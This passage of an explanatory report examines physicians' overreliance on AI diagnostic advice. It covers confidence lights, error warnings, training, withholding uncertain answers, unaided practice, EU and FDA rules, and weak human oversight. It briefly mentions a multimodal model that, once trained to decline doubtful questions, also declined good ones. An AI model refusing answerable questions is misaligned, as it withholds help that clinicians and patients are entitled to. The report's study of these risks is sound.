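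The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also received two "nudges". The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The second showed a rating of the recommendation for each case, as a number and a red, orange or green light. The rating was an average from three LLMs of different families.

Physicians who received both cues, the benchmark figure and the lights, scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more encouraging results on reducing overreliance, because the control group received the same advice with the same errors. However, the trial tested the cues only together, so it is unclear whether the benchmark figure added anything to the effect of the lights.

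The 7.6-point gain also combines the effect on wrong advice with the effect on right advice. Since half the vignettes contained errors, very different changes in behavior could produce the same average:

| Effect of the cues | Change when advice is wrong | Change when advice is right | Average in the trial | Average if the AI is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better resistance, no cost | +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
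| Better resistance, less use of right advice | +20.0 points | −4.8 points | +7.6 points | −2.3 points |

Both rows are hypothetical. In a hospital with an accurate AI, the cues would help in the first row and do harm in the second, even though the trial's overall result would be the same. The overall result alone therefore doesn't show that the cues meet both parts of the test for a useful measure.

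The lights could increase overreliance if they are often wrong. A physician who sees a green light beside a wrong recommendation has two reasons to believe it, and may check less carefully than she would with no light at all. Suppose an AI is wrong in ten of 100 cases, and physicians normally follow five of those ten wrong recommendations. With the lights, they follow 20% of wrong recommendations marked red and 90% of those marked green:

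| Wrong recommendations marked red | Followed despite a red light | Followed with a green light | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 of 10 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

In this example, when the advice is wrong, the lights do more harm than good unless they mark at least six of the ten errors red. Red lights on correct recommendations would do further harm by making physicians reject corrections they need.

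The errors in the trial may have been easier for the lights to flag than real errors would be in a hospital. Researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three LLMs that rated them were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. ChatGPT's natural errors may come from gaps or misconceptions in published text that other LLMs were also trained on. The raters would then be most likely to approve the errors that all the models share. A hospital should test such a signal on the AI's real mistakes before showing it to staff.

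An AI's own confidence score can fail in the same way, as ChatGPT Health's did. Agreement among three separate models may be a better signal than one system's confidence score, but all three can still give the same wrong answer.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is much easier to provide than a confidence signal. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with students and people recruited online, none of them chosen for medical expertise. Participants looked at pictures of cells in two colours and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, which they could do by judging which colour was more common. A supposed AI system labelled the first 60 pictures and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of colours.

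| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors on the ten pictures with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% |
| | 80% are correct | 20% |
| | None | 29% |
| Second (198 people) | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| | None | about 30% |
| Third (243 people) | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 32% |
| | None | 35% |
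| | Warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

In the first experiment, people who were told that 20% of recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who were told nothing about accuracy, although the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that hospitals and developers should emphasise error rates over accuracy. This advice may be sensible, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant.

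The general warning worked in the second experiment but not in the third, where warned participants made nearly as many errors as unwarned ones while the AI was on. Both groups made about eight times as many errors on those pictures as people without AI.

Lack of awareness of the AI's errors can't explain this failure. In the third experiment, 85% of warned participants and 81% of unwarned ones said they had noticed AI errors. Those who had noticed estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 16.7%. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but still followed it on some of the pictures it got wrong. A clinician also can't tell from a warning at the start of a session which outputs to distrust.

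The warnings did not seem to make people reject correct advice. However, participants found most pictures so easy that they hardly needed help, so underreliance would have been hard to detect. The best evidence comes from one harder set of pictures in the third experiment, on which people without AI had an error rate of 13%. With correct advice, the rate was 5% among warned participants and 3% among unwarned ones, so warned participants still got most of the benefit.

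Warnings could do more harm in a hospital, where clinicians often need the AI's help and can't check its answer by comparing two colours. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw a system make errors, even though its performance stayed within the expected range. A warning that gives an accurate error rate might prevent some of this loss of trust, because people would be less surprised by the first mistake.

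### Training

Hospitals often respond to overreliance with training, but there is little evidence that general training prevents it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Lowering clinicians' trust in AI may not be enough to prevent overreliance. In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Teaching clinicians to be suspicious of AI may fail in the same way if they have no quick way to check an answer or no better diagnosis in mind.

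More promising courses would have trainees practise the decisions they will make at work. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and did diagnostic exercises using a chatbot. In such exercises, students could be required to find evidence against a suggestion before accepting it. The exercises could also include known errors, so that students learn what a plausible wrong answer looks like in their field.

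A fair test of training would compare how trained and untrained clinicians respond to both correct and incorrect AI advice. If researchers tested only incorrect advice, a course that taught clinicians to reject all AI advice would appear fully effective.

### Withholding uncertain answers

An AI can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose 90 of its 100 answers are right, and it withholds the 15 least certain, nine of them right and six wrong. Clinicians would then see four wrong answers instead of ten, but they would lose nine right ones.

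A cut-off for withholding the AI's answers could help some clinicians and harm others, depending on how accurate they are on the withheld cases. The AI would have been right on 60% of these. A specialist who is right on 70% by herself would do better alone than by copying the AI, but a family doctor who is right on only 50% would do better with the AI's answers.

Withholding low-confidence answers can't remove errors that an AI makes with high confidence. Training a model to decline doubtful questions can also make it decline good ones, as happened with one of the multimodal models.

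An AI image reader that leaves an uncertain area unmarked could replace a commission error with an omission error, so the screen should show that the AI could not assess the area.

### Practice without AI

Regular work without AI might protect the skills clinicians need to spot AI's mistakes. The evidence on deskilling is mixed and doesn't show how much practice would be enough. The Polish endoscopists whose detection rate fell were still performing some colonoscopies without AI, so if AI caused the fall, that unaided work did not prevent it.

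Unaided practice may also need feedback. After Vicente and Matute switched the AI off in their third experiment, unwarned participants still got 24% of the kind of picture it had mislabelled wrong, compared with 15% for warned participants and 6% for people who had never seen its advice. Participants seem to have learned the AI's mistake, and some kept making it on their own. A clinician who has learned such a mistake will repeat it in unaided sessions unless someone shows her the right answer.

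A hospital could also use unaided sessions to track whether its staff's own accuracy was falling, if the sessions included cases with known diagnoses. It would need to use past cases or have a second reader use the AI, so that no patient lost the benefit of a useful system.

### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a safeguard for high-risk AI. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

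Those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, delayed the Act's high-risk rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices that an outside body must assess. For other high-risk systems, it delayed the rules until 2 December 2027.

US law addresses reliance in its definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software for health professionals from that definition if it meets four criteria. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so AI image readers remain devices. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the fourth criterion, under which software must enable professionals to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" so that they do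 not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. FDA issued the current version on 29 January, replacing one from 6 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the January changes as incremental.

One of those changes is that FDA now says software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The National Law Review adds that FDA will consider how automated the software is. This fits the evidence that people check less when they are busy and checking is hard. But Covington notes that FDA has not settled which decisions count as time-critical, so a developer may not know whether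 a tool for a crowded emergency department qualifies for the exemption.

The FDA has also become more willing to exempt software that gives a single recommendation, as Hardian Health explains. Showing a list of options instead does not necessarily reduce overreliance. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses followed more of its wrong answers than those who saw one diagnosis.

The US exemption requires software to let clinicians review the basis for its advice, but it does not require clinicians to do so. An LLM that displays its sources might meet this requirement and still mislead doctors, as CORA sometimes did. The guidance covers only tools for professionals, Covington says, not those for patients, who are usually less able to review the basis for an answer.

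### When overseers defer

A duty to oversee AI protects patients only if the people overseeing it notice its errors and act on them. In the heart-sound experiment, only 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, although by the end it was getting every recording wrong. Even when asked directly about changes in the system, only 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

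Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The first requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard at the start of the experiment, when they were right 81% of the time with an AI that was right 90% of the time. They failed the second once the AI deteriorated, because they did worse with its help than without it. They caught some of its errors, so their oversight had some value, but a hospital could not have relied on them to prevent harm from a faulty system.

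Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills it requires. A hospital could give a doctor the power to override an AI and consider the duty met, even if she had 30 seconds for each case and almost never used that power. The doctor might then take the blame for an error that the developer or hospital was better placed to prevent.

Individual clinicians are also poorly placed to notice a gradual decline in an AI's accuracy. Suppose its error rate rises from 5% to 15%. A doctor who checks 20 outputs would expect to find three errors instead of one. But even at the old rate, she would have about an 8% chance of finding three or more, so she could reasonably attribute them to chance. A hospital that checked 400 outputs would expect 60 errors instead of 20, which is far too large a difference to attribute to chance.

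Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for monitoring AI systems. Hospitals and developers can compare results across many patients and look for groups in which the AI does badly. Clinicians would still have to decide whether an output fits each patient, because a system that is accurate on average can be wrong about an individual.

A hospital can test whether its clinicians can tell right AI advice from wrong before relying on them as a safeguard. It could give them past cases with some right and some wrong advice, record their answers before and after they see the advice, and calculate RAIR and RSR. If they gave up half of their right answers when the AI was wrong, the hospital would need to improve the tool or the checking process, or allow more time for checking, before using the system on patients.
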